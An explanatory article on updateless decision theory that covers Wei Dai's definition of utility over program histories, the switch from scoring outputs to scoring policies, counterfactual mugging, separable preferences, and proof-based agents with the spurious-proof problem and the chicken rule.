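# Utility functions over the outputs of mathematical computations in updateless decision theory

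## Programs, their outputs, and choosing a policy in advance

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents that are themselves computer programs. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed it in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. A UDT agent follows the plan that looked best before it observed anything, and it does not discard possibilities when it makes an observation. Unusually, its preferences are about how certain programs run or what they return. Dai says the physical universe can also be treated as a very large program that contains the agent, so a preference about the world, such as wanting warmth or money, becomes a preference about how that program runs. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2021, also attaches value to computations but defines that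 value differently.

### Programs and what they return

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow mechanically. Its input is the data it starts with, and its output is what it returns when it stops. Here are two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
A(n):  total = 0
       for i = 1 to n:  total = total + i
       return total

B(n):  return n * (n + 1) / 2
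```

On input 4, program A sets the total to 0 and then to 1, 3, 6 and 10. Program B multiplies 4 by 5 and halves the result. Both return 10, and their outputs also match for every other positive whole number. They differ in their execution traces, the full sequences of steps they take (Dai's term is "execution history"). Someone who cares about traces might have a reason to prefer A to B, but someone who cares only about outputs has none.

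The standard mathematical model of a program is the machine that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite number of internal states, a tape divided into cells, and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. A finite table lists what the machine does in each state on each symbol. Since the table is a string of symbols, one program can serve as input to another. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which takes any machine's table together with an input and does what that machine would do. For the same reason, one program can run or inspect another program that is an agent, and most of the cases below depend on this.

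Not every program stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* describes a machine that searches systematically for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem (the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2) and halts if it finds one. For more than three centuries, nobody knew whether this machine would halt. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, which showed that the machine never halts. A program that runs forever has a trace but returns no output.

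No program can sort all the halting programs from the rest. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual short proof. Suppose some procedure H could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Then one could write a program q that takes a program p as input and uses H to check whether p halts on its own text. If H outputs yes, q loops forever; if H outputs no, q halts at once. When run on its own text, q would therefore halt exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

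Most textbooks credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper never discusses halting, and that the now-familiar argument may be due to Stephen Kleene (1952) and Martin Davis (1958). They still give Turing qualified credit because he proved a closely equivalent problem undecidable. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still settle particular cases, as Wiles did. If a program halts, we can find out by running it for long enough. We can also recognize when a program is repeating the same steps forever. The hard cases are programs that neither halt nor repeat themselves.

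### Expected utility and policies

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by how probable its outcome is if the agent takes the action.

A walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is a nuisance and has a utility of 6 whatever the weather. Going without it has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. If the chance of rain is 0.3, going without it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. This is more than 6, so the walker leaves the umbrella at home.

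Suppose the walker looks at the sky before choosing, and 4 mornings in 10 are cloudy. Rain follows 3 of those 4 and never follows a clear morning. The ordinary procedure is to update and then choose. On seeing clouds, the walker drops the clear mornings from consideration, and the chance of rain rises to 3/4. Going without the umbrella is then worth only 2.5, so the walker takes it. On a clear morning, going without is worth 10, so the walker leaves the umbrella behind.

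The walker can instead choose a policy beforehand. A policy maps every input the agent might receive to the output it would give. With two inputs (cloudy, clear) and two outputs (take, leave), there are four policies, and the walker can score each one by the original probabilities. Always taking the umbrella scores 6, never taking it scores 7, and taking it only when the sky is clear scores 4.6. The best policy is to take it only when the sky is cloudy, which scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.4. The walker then looks up and does what the policy lists for that sky, without changing the probabilities.

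*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes choosing a policy in advance. A policy is a function f from the set X of possible inputs to the set Y of possible outputs. Before it receives any input, the agent computes the expected utility of every f it might be implementing and chooses the best one, f\*. When it receives an input x, it returns f\*(x). Dai's first version scored single outputs, one input at a time. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates his switch to scoring whole policies to 18 February 2010.

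The two procedures recommend the same behavior for the walker because the weather does not depend on what the walker would do about it. The second procedure only takes more work. The two can recommend different behavior when something in the world responds to the agent's policy itself.

### A decision that counts in more than one place

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice, and put the million in the second box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. The problem is which option the agent should choose, given that the contents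 of the boxes can no longer change.

Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, includes Nozick's own statement of the two opposing arguments. According to the first, an agent who takes both boxes will almost certainly find the second one empty, while an agent who takes only the second will almost certainly find $1,000,000 in it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, which is barely better than chance. According to the second argument, the money is already in place or already missing, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one.

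Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a resolution, 89 would have taken only the second box and 37 would have taken both. (The other 22 proposed some form of cheating or denied that the situation was possible.)

Nozick sided with taking both, and he had a good reason to distrust the first argument. He imagined a man who may have inherited a gene that causes a fatal disease and also inclines its carriers to scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because academics are more likely to carry the gene. Nozick rightly called this reasoning wild, because the choice is evidence about the man's genes but does not change them. On this view, the choice between one box and both is likewise evidence about what the box contains but does not change its contents.

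Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, which sets out a close relative of UDT, reply that a gene and a predictor are connected to the decision in different ways. The predictor works by building some model of how the agent decides, whereas the gene does not work by evaluating the man's reasoning about careers. If the predictor's model is accurate, it reaches the same answer as the agent for the same reason that two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048.

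Programs A and B return the same output for 4, even if they run decades apart and no signal passes between them. If the agent is a program and the predictor's forecast comes from that program, or from another that always gives the same answers, then the agent's decision appears first in the forecast and again when the agent chooses which boxes to take. An agent that asks "what if this program returns 'one box'?" therefore has to change the decision in both places. If the predictor's model is imperfect, the link between the two is weaker but still exists.

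This does not refute the view that only causes and effects should count in a decision. Both sides agree that the agent's action does not cause the earlier forecast, but they disagree about whether an agent should consider a purely mathematical connection between two computations. UDT considers it from the start, and the connection is at least not mysterious when the agent really is a program.

Because of the same link, an agent that updates on what it observes can act differently from one that chooses its policy in advance. In a problem due to the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Yudkowsky and Soares restate with numbers, a traveler is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can judge with 99% accuracy whether the traveler means to pay. Death counts as a loss of $1,000,000. Once in the city, a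 traveler who updates compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing, and keeps the money. A traveler who chooses a policy in advance compares the expected losses from the desert. If the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest travelers, paying on arrival has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and not paying has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. This traveler therefore pays, even though by then the traveler is already safe and gains nothing by paying.

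Some philosophers think the policy-chooser makes a mistake by paying in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares report that defenders of causal decision theory such as Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept both that it is rational to bind oneself in advance if one can, and that it is rational to keep the money if one has not. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent who would gain by binding itself should act as though it had. They also consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if the agent would leave the first behind on seeing both full. An agent who treats its choice as evidence, and who updates on what it sees, will take both boxes when both are full. It would therefore pay to wear a blindfold, because it expects to end up poorer if it sees the money, whereas an agent who settles on a policy beforehand has no need for one.

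### Uncertain mathematics and a weighting of all programs

If an agent that weighs policies in this way is a deterministic program, its code and input already determine what it will return, but it does not know the answer while it is still deliberating. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that mathematics already settles but that the agent has not yet worked out. The Fermat machine is another example. A mathematician in 1980 might reasonably have put the chance that it would never halt at 95%, although there was no possible world in which it did halt. To be certain, the mathematician needed a proof rather than more evidence about the physical world.

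Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of how to reason from the supposition that a program returns something other than its actual output. Dai assumed a subroutine that supplies the needed probabilities, and he called how it should work an open problem.

The agent may also be unsure which program its world corresponds to, or it may care about many programs at once. In either case, it must assign weights to infinitely many programs. The weights cannot all be equal, because any fixed positive weight would add up to infinity. The usual proposal is the universal prior, which gives a program of length n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight.

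That rule alone is not enough to keep the total finite. There are two strings of length 1, weighing 1/2 each, then four of length 2 weighing 1/4 each, and so on; every length contributes a full 1. The remedy is to use a prefix-free programming language, one in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Here is a toy language with four programs:

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Output |
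|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 7 |
| 111 | 3 | 1/8 | none (never halts) |

The weights add up to exactly 1. Suppose we flip a fair coin for each bit and stop as soon as the flips spell out a complete program. A particular program of length n comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and no run of flips can produce two programs, since one would have to be the beginning of the other. The weights are therefore probabilities of mutually exclusive events, so their sum can never exceed 1. The argument also holds for a universal machine with infinitely many programs. If some runs of flips never spell out a program, the sum is less than 1.

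The weight of an output is the sum of the weights of the programs that return it. In the toy language, the output 7 gets 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 and the output 3 gets 1/4, while the remaining 1/8 goes to a program that returns nothing. For a universal machine, the weight of an output depends on which programs halt, and no program can compute such weights exactly in general. The weights also depend on the choice of machine, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another.

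We still need to say what the utility function should take as its argument when the agent is a program. The walker's utility function took weather and umbrellas, and the traveler's took dollars and survival. In Dai's setting, the agent is a program S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y. S may run inside many larger programs at once, some of which are worlds and others predictions of what S will do. Its utility function could take X, the state of one particular physical world, the outputs of the programs in which S runs, or the full execution traces of those programs.

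## Wei Dai's original definition of preferences over program histories

In Dai's 2009 definition, the utility function takes one execution history for each program the agent cares about and returns a single number for all of them together.

Dai puts the reader in the position of the decision algorithm S, which has access to its own source code and its input X. The algorithm cannot choose an output Y by running S and copying the result, because the question is how to write S in the first place. Dai therefore asks what would be different if S returned Y on input X instead of another string Z.

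### What follows from an output

Here are three programs. T is a rewritten version of S that takes different steps but always returns the same output:

```
P1():  if S(X) == "yes":  return 1
       else:              return 0

P2():  if T(X) == "yes":  return 1
       else:              return 0

P3():  return 7
```

If S returns "yes" on input X, then P1 returns 1. We can work this out by following P1 line by line from the point where it calls S. Dai calls such effects computational consequences. P2 never calls S, but T(X) must equal S(X), so P2 also returns 1. Dai calls this a logical consequence, a wider class that includes computational consequences. P3 returns 7 whatever S returns, so S can ignore it.

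A predictor in Newcomb's problem could be like P1 or P2. The relation between S and T can also be partial. For example, T might return only the first bit of S's output, or give the same output as S on only some inputs.

Such relations can be hard to recognize. No algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always return the same output, for much the same reason that no algorithm solves the halting problem. Dai leaves the task of recognizing them to the subroutine that supplies S with probabilities, which he calls S's mathematical intuition.

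### The utility function and the formula

The programmer gives S a list of world programs ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩ and a utility function U. U takes a vector ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where each Ei is a history of Pi. Dai regards translating human preferences about the physical universe into this form as a major open problem.

McAllister writes the expected utility of returning Y on input X as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

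where the sum runs over every vector E of histories the programs might have, as far as the agent or its programmers know. The symbols mean the following:

- X is the input that S has received, and Y is one output it could return.
- E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ is one possible way for all the programs on the list to run.
- U(E) is the utility of all the programs running in that way.
- M is the mathematical intuition. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that every program Pi would have the history Ei if S returned Y on input X.

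S computes this sum for each possible Y and returns the Y with the highest total. The formalism's only requirement on M is that, for any fixed X and Y, the probabilities M(X, Y, E) add up to 1. Dai imagines S looking at the source code of the world programs, but McAllister notes that S only needs to know enough about the programs to estimate how they would run.

The formula contains X, but the agent does not treat X as evidence. LessWrong's wiki entry *updateless decision theory* compares this first version of the theory with a rule that maximizes expected utility conditional on both the action and the observations. UDT does not condition on the observations. It uses X only to identify which call to S the agent is deciding about. The agent supposes that S returns Y on X, but does not rule out worlds without X on the grounds that it has seen X.

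Because U takes histories as input, it can distinguish between programs that return the same output, and it can depend on how a program runs even if the program never halts. An agent that cares only about outputs is a special case, in which U gives the same number to any two vectors whose programs return the same outputs.

### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first worked example is Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem. A predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

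In simplified form, Dai's world program is:

```
P(coin):  balance = 100
          if coin is heads and S("heads") returns "pay":
              balance = balance - 100
          if coin is tails and Predict(S, "heads") returns "pay":
              balance = balance + 10000
```

P("heads") and P("tails") count as two programs on the agent's list. The utility function is the average of their final balances. Neither program returns anything, so the utility function has to read the balance from each program's history.

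An agent that updates on seeing heads compares a balance of $0 with a balance of $100 and refuses to pay. A UDT agent also considers P("tails"). That program never calls S on "heads", but it calls Predict, whose result depends on what S would return on "heads". If Predict is always right, paying leads to balances of $0 and $10,100, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050. Refusing leads to $100 in both programs, with an expected utility of 100, so the UDT agent pays.

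Now suppose Predict is right with probability p, whichever output S returns:

| Output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails, prediction right | Balance after tails, prediction wrong | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0 | 10,100 | 100 | 50 + 5,000p |
| refuse | 100 | 100 | 10,100 | 5,100 − 5,000p |

Paying is better when 50 + 5,000p is greater than 5,100 − 5,000p, or when p exceeds 0.505. A predictor only slightly better than chance is enough because the possible gain is a hundred times the payment.

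Many people find this harder to accept than paying the driver in Parfit's desert. The traveler who pays in the city is alive because they are someone who pays. The agent that pays Omega loses $100 and gets nothing for it, since the $10,000 was only available on tails. Someone building the agent before the flip would certainly want it to pay, but that doesn't show that an agent which already knows the coin landed heads has any reason to care about P("tails").

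Dai's definition doesn't supply such a reason. It describes an agent whose utility function includes both programs, with weights that stay the same after the flip. Paying is the better choice for that agent. People who think the agent should refuse can reject the utility function without finding a mistake in the calculation.

### Bayesian predictions without updating

Dai's second example concerns whether a UDT agent can learn from experience if it never discards possibilities. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. The agent watches them being drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, it states a probability q that the next ball is red. It scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white, and its utility is the average total score over all possible orders of the ten balls.

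There are 10! = 3,628,800 orders if we count each ball separately. Suppose the first ball was red, so the input to S is the history "red". S gets this input in the 1,814,400 orders that begin with a red ball. The second ball is red in 806,400 of these and white in the other 1,008,000. The predictions for this input therefore contribute

806,400 · log₂ q + 1,008,000 · log₂(1 − q)

to the total score. This is highest when q = 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9, which is also the answer an ordinary Bayesian would give after updating, because four of the nine remaining balls are red.

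The UDT agent still counts the orders that begin with a white ball, but they contribute the same amount whatever it says after "red", so they cancel out when it compares one value of q with another. Dai makes the general point in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that if a program never calls S on input X and doesn't depend on that output in any other way, S can ignore the program when choosing the output. S doesn't need to set the program's probability to zero and rescale the rest. In counterfactual mugging, S cannot ignore P("tails"), because Predict links it to the output on "heads".

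### The 2010 correction

The formula above, which Dai later named UDT1, scores one output for one input. In the urn example, Dai had also suggested a cruder method that searches over whole policies by generating random functions from histories to predictions and seeing which has the best average score. He assumed the two methods would agree, since each copy of the agent takes into account how its output is correlated with those of the other copies, but he then found an apparent counterexample.

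An experimenter makes two copies of an agent, gives one the input 1 and the other the input 2, and asks each for a letter, A or B. The copies cannot communicate. If their letters differ, each gets $10; otherwise, neither gets anything. Both copies want to maximize their combined winnings.

On input 1, a UDT1 agent gives A a score of 20 times the probability that copy 2 would return B if copy 1 returned A. It gives B a score of 20 times the probability that copy 2 would return A if copy 1 returned B. Nothing in the problem favors either letter, so a mathematical intuition that treats them alike makes these scores equal. Copy 2 has the same tie. If S breaks ties alphabetically, both copies return A and get nothing.

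A UDT1 agent succeeds here if its mathematical intuition makes it certain that copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. Copy 1 then expects 20 from A and 0 from B, copy 2 expects 20 from B and 0 from A, and both are right. But this is a weak defense of UDT1, because we chose the intuition knowing what the answer should be. The formalism also permits an intuition that makes each copy certain the other will return B, in which case both return A.

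Problems can arise even without ties. Suppose the total is $30 if copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B, but $20 if copy 1 returns B and copy 2 returns A. Suppose also that copy 1 is sure copy 2 will return A, and copy 2 is sure copy 1 will return B. Each copy then expects $20 if it returns the letter the other predicts and nothing if it switches. Both beliefs are correct, and each output is the best available given that copy's belief, but the copies get $10 less than they could have.

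Dai's corrected version, UDT1.1, scores the policy as a whole. In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E).

M(f, E) is now the probability that the world programs would have the histories in E if the agent implemented f. The agent returns f\*(X), where f\* is the policy with the highest total. In the original version of the game, the four policies score as follows:

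| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 20 |
| B | A | 20 |
| B | B | 0 |

There is still a tie, but it is now harmless. Both copies make the same calculation before they use their inputs, so any fixed rule for breaking ties leads them to the same policy. If they choose the first policy in alphabetical order, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already proposed something similar. In that proposal, S returns the output its creator would have listed for X, given enough time and computing power to write a lookup table with the best output for every possible input. Such a table is a policy. It can cover an agent that acts many times because X includes the agent's memories, so a later decision is an entry for a longer X.

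Scoring policies takes much more computation than scoring outputs. If the input is 10 bits long and there are two possible outputs, UDT1 computes two sums. UDT1.1 computes one for each way of assigning an output to each of the 1,024 possible inputs, which makes 2^1024 sums, a number with 309 digits. Both formulas describe a brute-force search, and Dai says that a real agent would need a cleverer method.

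UDT1.1 also does not specify the mathematical intuition any further. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats policy selection and logical counterfactuals (what would follow if an algorithm returned something else) as separate insights. Dai's correction concerns only policy selection, so a UDT1.1 agent can still choose a bad policy if its intuition gives poor estimates of what would follow from it.

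### Separable preferences

The utility function U is the same in UDT1 and UDT1.1, and the definition lets it depend on the histories in any way at all. Dai singles out a simpler case, in which what the agent wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Its preferences are then separable, and we can write them as

U(E) = w1 · u1(E1) + w2 · u2(E2) + …,

where wi is the weight of program Pi and ui is a utility function for that program's history alone. Dai describes the weights as a probability distribution over programs, although whether they represent beliefs is open to dispute.

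The utility function U in counterfactual mugging has this form, with a weight of 1/2 for each side of the coin. The predictor's accuracy p is part of M, because it concerns how P("tails") would run. The weights and p both enter the calculation as probabilities, but an agent that learned more about the code of Predict would revise p and not the weights.

When preferences are separable, the mathematical intuition has less to estimate. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the agent can estimate how each program would run, score each program separately, and add up the weighted scores. It doesn't need to know whether good histories of P1 tend to occur with good histories of P2.

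Some simple preferences are not separable. Suppose P1 and P2 each return a single bit, and the agent wants the bits to match. Let U be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and write U(a, b) for the utility when P1 returns a and P2 returns b. Suppose that U could be written as u1(E1) + u2(E2), with any weights already included in u1 and u2. Choose one history for each program and each bit. Then

U(0, 0) + U(1, 1) = u1(0) + u2(0) + u1(1) + u2(1) = U(0, 1) + U(1, 0).

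The left side is 1 + 1 = 2 and the right side is 0 + 0 = 0, so no such u1 and u2 exist. The same is true for any other numbers that make both matching pairs better than both mismatched pairs, because the left side is still larger than the right.

This agent's mathematical intuition has to give joint probabilities for both programs, because separate estimates for each don't determine its expected utility. Suppose the agent knows only that each program returns 1 with probability 1/2. Its expected utility is 1 if the bits always match, 0 if they always differ, and 1/2 if they are independent. The need for joint probabilities is why M takes a whole vector of histories.

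An example from the forum discussions of UDT compares two agents that care about how much chocolate they get in programs P1 and P2, written c1 and c2. The first agent values the total, c1 + c2. Its preferences are separable, and it behaves as though it gave the two programs equal probability. The second agent values the product, c1 × c2. If each agent has four pieces to divide between the programs, the first is indifferent to how they are divided, while the second wants two in each and considers all four in one program worthless.

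The product fails the same test as the matching bits, since 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 but 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. It is a milder case because, if the amounts are always positive, the separable sum log c1 + log c2 ranks definite outcomes in the same order as the product. The two utility functions can lead to different choices only when the agent is uncertain how the programs will run. For example, an even chance between one piece in each program and two pieces in each has an expected product of 2.5, while a guaranteed one piece in P1 and two in P2 has a product of 2. An agent that cares about the product prefers the gamble, but an agent that uses the logarithms is indifferent.

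Non-separable preferences conflict with the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that what someone prefers in one possible world should not depend on what happens in the others. Dai illustrates the conflict with three boxes. One visibly contains an apple and another an orange, and both are free. The third costs a penny and contains one fruit or the other, depending on a coin flip that has already taken place. If each fruit is worth the same to the agent however the coin landed, the third box is worth the average of the two fruits minus a penny, so it can't be worth more than the better fruit. But if P1 is the world where the coin landed heads and P2 is the world where it landed tails, a UDT agent might want an apple in one and an orange in the other, and it would then pay the penny.

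The 2026 LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* argues that dropping independence doesn't make an agent irrational or exploitable, and that work on UDT has been converging on this view from a different direction. Dai's definition supports part of that argument because it allows preferences like those about the boxes, but it doesn't require them. An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging has separable preferences instead, and it takes tails into account only because its output on "heads" affects what happens in the tails case.

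An agent with non-separable preferences still maximizes expected utility over whole vectors of histories. UDT1 and UDT1.1 both average U(E) using the probabilities that M supplies, so independence still holds for gambles over how the entire list of programs will run. Dai called this averaging a placeholder until someone worked out the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

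## Utility as a number that one program returns

In 2010 and 2011, Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it on LessWrong) and Vladimir Nesov worked out a version of UDT that replaces Dai's mathematical intuition with a search for proofs, and the list of histories with a single number.

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a world program U() that takes no input and returns a utility. The agent A() is a smaller program that U() calls. Both are deterministic, and A() has the source code of both. Its task is to make U() return as high a number as possible. (The parentheses distinguish the program U() from Dai's utility function U, which takes histories as input.)

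Here is Newcomb's problem in this form. A() returns 1 to take only the second box and 2 to take both:

```
U():  box1 = 1000
      box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1, otherwise 0
      if A() == 1:  return box2
      else:         return box1 + box2
```

The first call to A() is the prediction, and the second is the choice. The program computes the agent's winnings and returns them, so there is no separate utility function.

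### Controlling a constant

A program that takes no input can return only one value. The code of U() and A() determines the value U() returns before either program runs, so it seems odd to say that A() can raise it.

*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) starts from the usual control problem, in which a solver is given a function from choices to outcomes and looks for the choice with the best outcome. U(), however, takes no arguments. Treating its calls to A() as inputs fails in Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs another program, A2(), which always returns the same output as A() but doesn't otherwise resemble it. An agent that varied only the visible call to A() would treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes.

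Nesov concludes that the problem shouldn't specify how the outcome depends on the agent, and that the agent should work this out from the code. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalizing good reasoning for agents that are part of their environment, also notes that such an agent's environment is not a function it can optimize in the usual way.

A() can't compute the value of U() by running it, since U() would call A(), which would run U() again, and so on forever. But A() can prove that if A() = 1, the second line of U() puts 1,000,000 in the second box and U() returns that amount, and that if A() = 2, the second box is empty and U() returns 1,000. Nesov calls a set of such conditional statements a "moral argument" for the action with the best consequence.

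The agent normally can't infer whether "A() = 1" is true before it decides, but it can make the statement true by returning 1. The conditional then implies that U() = 1,000,000. U() was always going to return 1,000,000 because A() was always going to reason this way and return 1.

Nesov named this ambient control because the agent has an effect wherever something about the world follows from its decision. The agent doesn't need to know where it is. He counts Dai's theory as an instance of ambient control in which the mathematical intuition subroutine makes the inference. LessWrong's *Ambient decision theory* describes Nesov's theory as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic instead of that subroutine.

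### Proofs from false premises

In formal logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if A() returns 1, "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 0" are both true, as is the same statement with any other number. Anyone who can prove that A() doesn't return 2 can prove all of these statements. Such a proof is spurious because it relies only on the premise being false, not on what U() would return if A() returned 2.

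Slepnev's first agent searches through all proofs up to some maximum length and takes the action for which it has found the highest utility. This partly protects it from spurious proofs. Suppose it found a proof that if it takes both boxes, U() returns a billion. It would then take both boxes and U() would return 1,000, so the proved statement would be false. This can't happen if the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. A spurious proof of a low utility does no harm either, as long as the agent also finds the genuine one and keeps the higher number.

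The weakness is the maximum proof length, which has to be large enough for the genuine proofs. The agent can't always determine a suitable value from the world program. Without a limit, it needs another rule for when to stop, such as stopping once it has one proof for each action. A spurious proof that an action has low utility can then lead the agent to reject a good action.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works through a simple case in which an agent can take $5 or $10, and U() returns the amount the agent takes. The agent uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose the agent knows its own search order and would find any proof that taking the $10 yields 0 before a proof that it yields 10.

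1. PA proves that if the agent takes the $5, U() returns 5. This follows from the code of U(), and the agent finds the proof.
2. Suppose PA also proves that the agent takes the $5. Then PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, so it proves that if the agent takes the $10, U() returns 0.
3. The agent finds this spurious proof first. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.

Steps 2 and 3 show that if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5. PA can prove this conditional itself. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ", then PA proves φ. So PA proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does take it. Nothing in the argument is false, including the statement that the $10 would yield 0, which is formally true because the agent doesn't take the $10.

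*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) uses Löb's theorem to construct a similar case with an agent that accepts proofs from someone else. The agent checks each proof, but the supplier can still get it to take the $5 by giving it a valid proof that this is the best action. An agent could also find such a proof by accident. If U() does a long calculation before returning 10, the genuine proof about the $10 gets longer, but the spurious one doesn't have to include that calculation and can stay about the same length. An agent that looks first where it expects short proofs might find the spurious one.

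This matters for Dai's formula too. Requiring the mathematical intuition to be accurate is not enough, because an intuition that yielded only true conditionals could still lead the agent to take the $5.

### The halting-oracle agent

Nesov's remedy is a rule he stated in April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." It became known as playing chicken with the universe. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) combines the rule with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. To find out whether a statement has a proof in PA, the agent uses the oracle to check whether a program that searches for the proof would ever halt, so it needs no limit on proof length.

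The agent runs as follows:

```
A():  1. if PA proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a
      2. for each action a, find a number u such that
         PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u"
      3. return the action with the highest u
```

Under Slepnev's instructions, the agent gives up if it finds no number for some action in line 2.

Here is what happens when A() runs inside the Newcomb program above.

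In line 1, the agent uses the oracle to check whether PA proves that A() ≠ 1. If it did, A() would immediately return 1, and PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so it does not prove that A() ≠ 1. For the same reason, it does not prove that A() ≠ 2.

**Line 2.** PA proves that if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000, and that if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000. Both proofs need only the code of U(). The agent can't find any other numbers. If PA also proved "if A() = 1 then U() = 42", it would prove that A() ≠ 1, because U() can't return both 42 and 1,000,000. We have just seen that PA doesn't prove A() ≠ 1.

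**Line 3.** The agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1. It takes one box, and U() returns 1,000,000.

If PA is sound, line 1 never makes the agent do anything, but it keeps PA from ruling out either action. A() doesn't return 2, and we can prove this if we assume that PA is sound, but PA can't. Slepnev says this gives a clear notion of optimality even though everything is deterministic: if PA proves that some action is optimal, the agent takes it.

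Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying, since the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether a UDT agent that could edit its source code would keep the rule. But he shows that something like it is unavoidable for a certain class of oracle agents, which test possible utilities for each action in a fixed order and keep the first one that PA proves. To guarantee the best result, such an agent must test the highest possible utility first for every action. If PA then proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would assign that action the highest utility and so have a reason to take it. This has much the same effect as line 1.

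The rule can also work without an oracle. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, supposes that we know an upper bound L on the length of the genuine proofs. If the agent also found a spurious proof no longer than L, combining it with the genuine proof for the same action would give a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that the agent doesn't take that action. So the agent only needs to check all proofs up to that length and do the opposite of any prediction it finds. But someone has to know L in advance, and L might depend on how many proofs the agent checks.

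### Utility defined by axioms

In October 2010, before the halting-oracle model, Nesov proposed a more general version in which the utility doesn't have to come from a program. The agent reasons in a theory such as PA or standard set theory, extended with two new symbols, A for the agent's actual action and U for the actual utility. Axioms define both. If there is a world program, the axioms for U can describe what it returns. Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's preference.

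For example, suppose action 1 selects a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and action 2 selects a machine that counts to ten and halts. The agent wants the selected machine to run forever. A world program that computed utility by running the machine would never return a number after action 1. We can instead define U by an axiom that sets it to 1 if the selected machine never halts and 0 if it does. An agent whose theory is strong enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem can then prove "if A = 1 then U = 1" and "if A = 2 then U = 0".

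The action can have an indirect definition too, but the agent also needs an explicit list of actions that it knows how to perform, because proving that the best action is "whatever A turns out to be" wouldn't help it. The possible utilities need explicit descriptions so that the agent can compare them. They don't have to be whole numbers, though comparing real numbers raises other problems.

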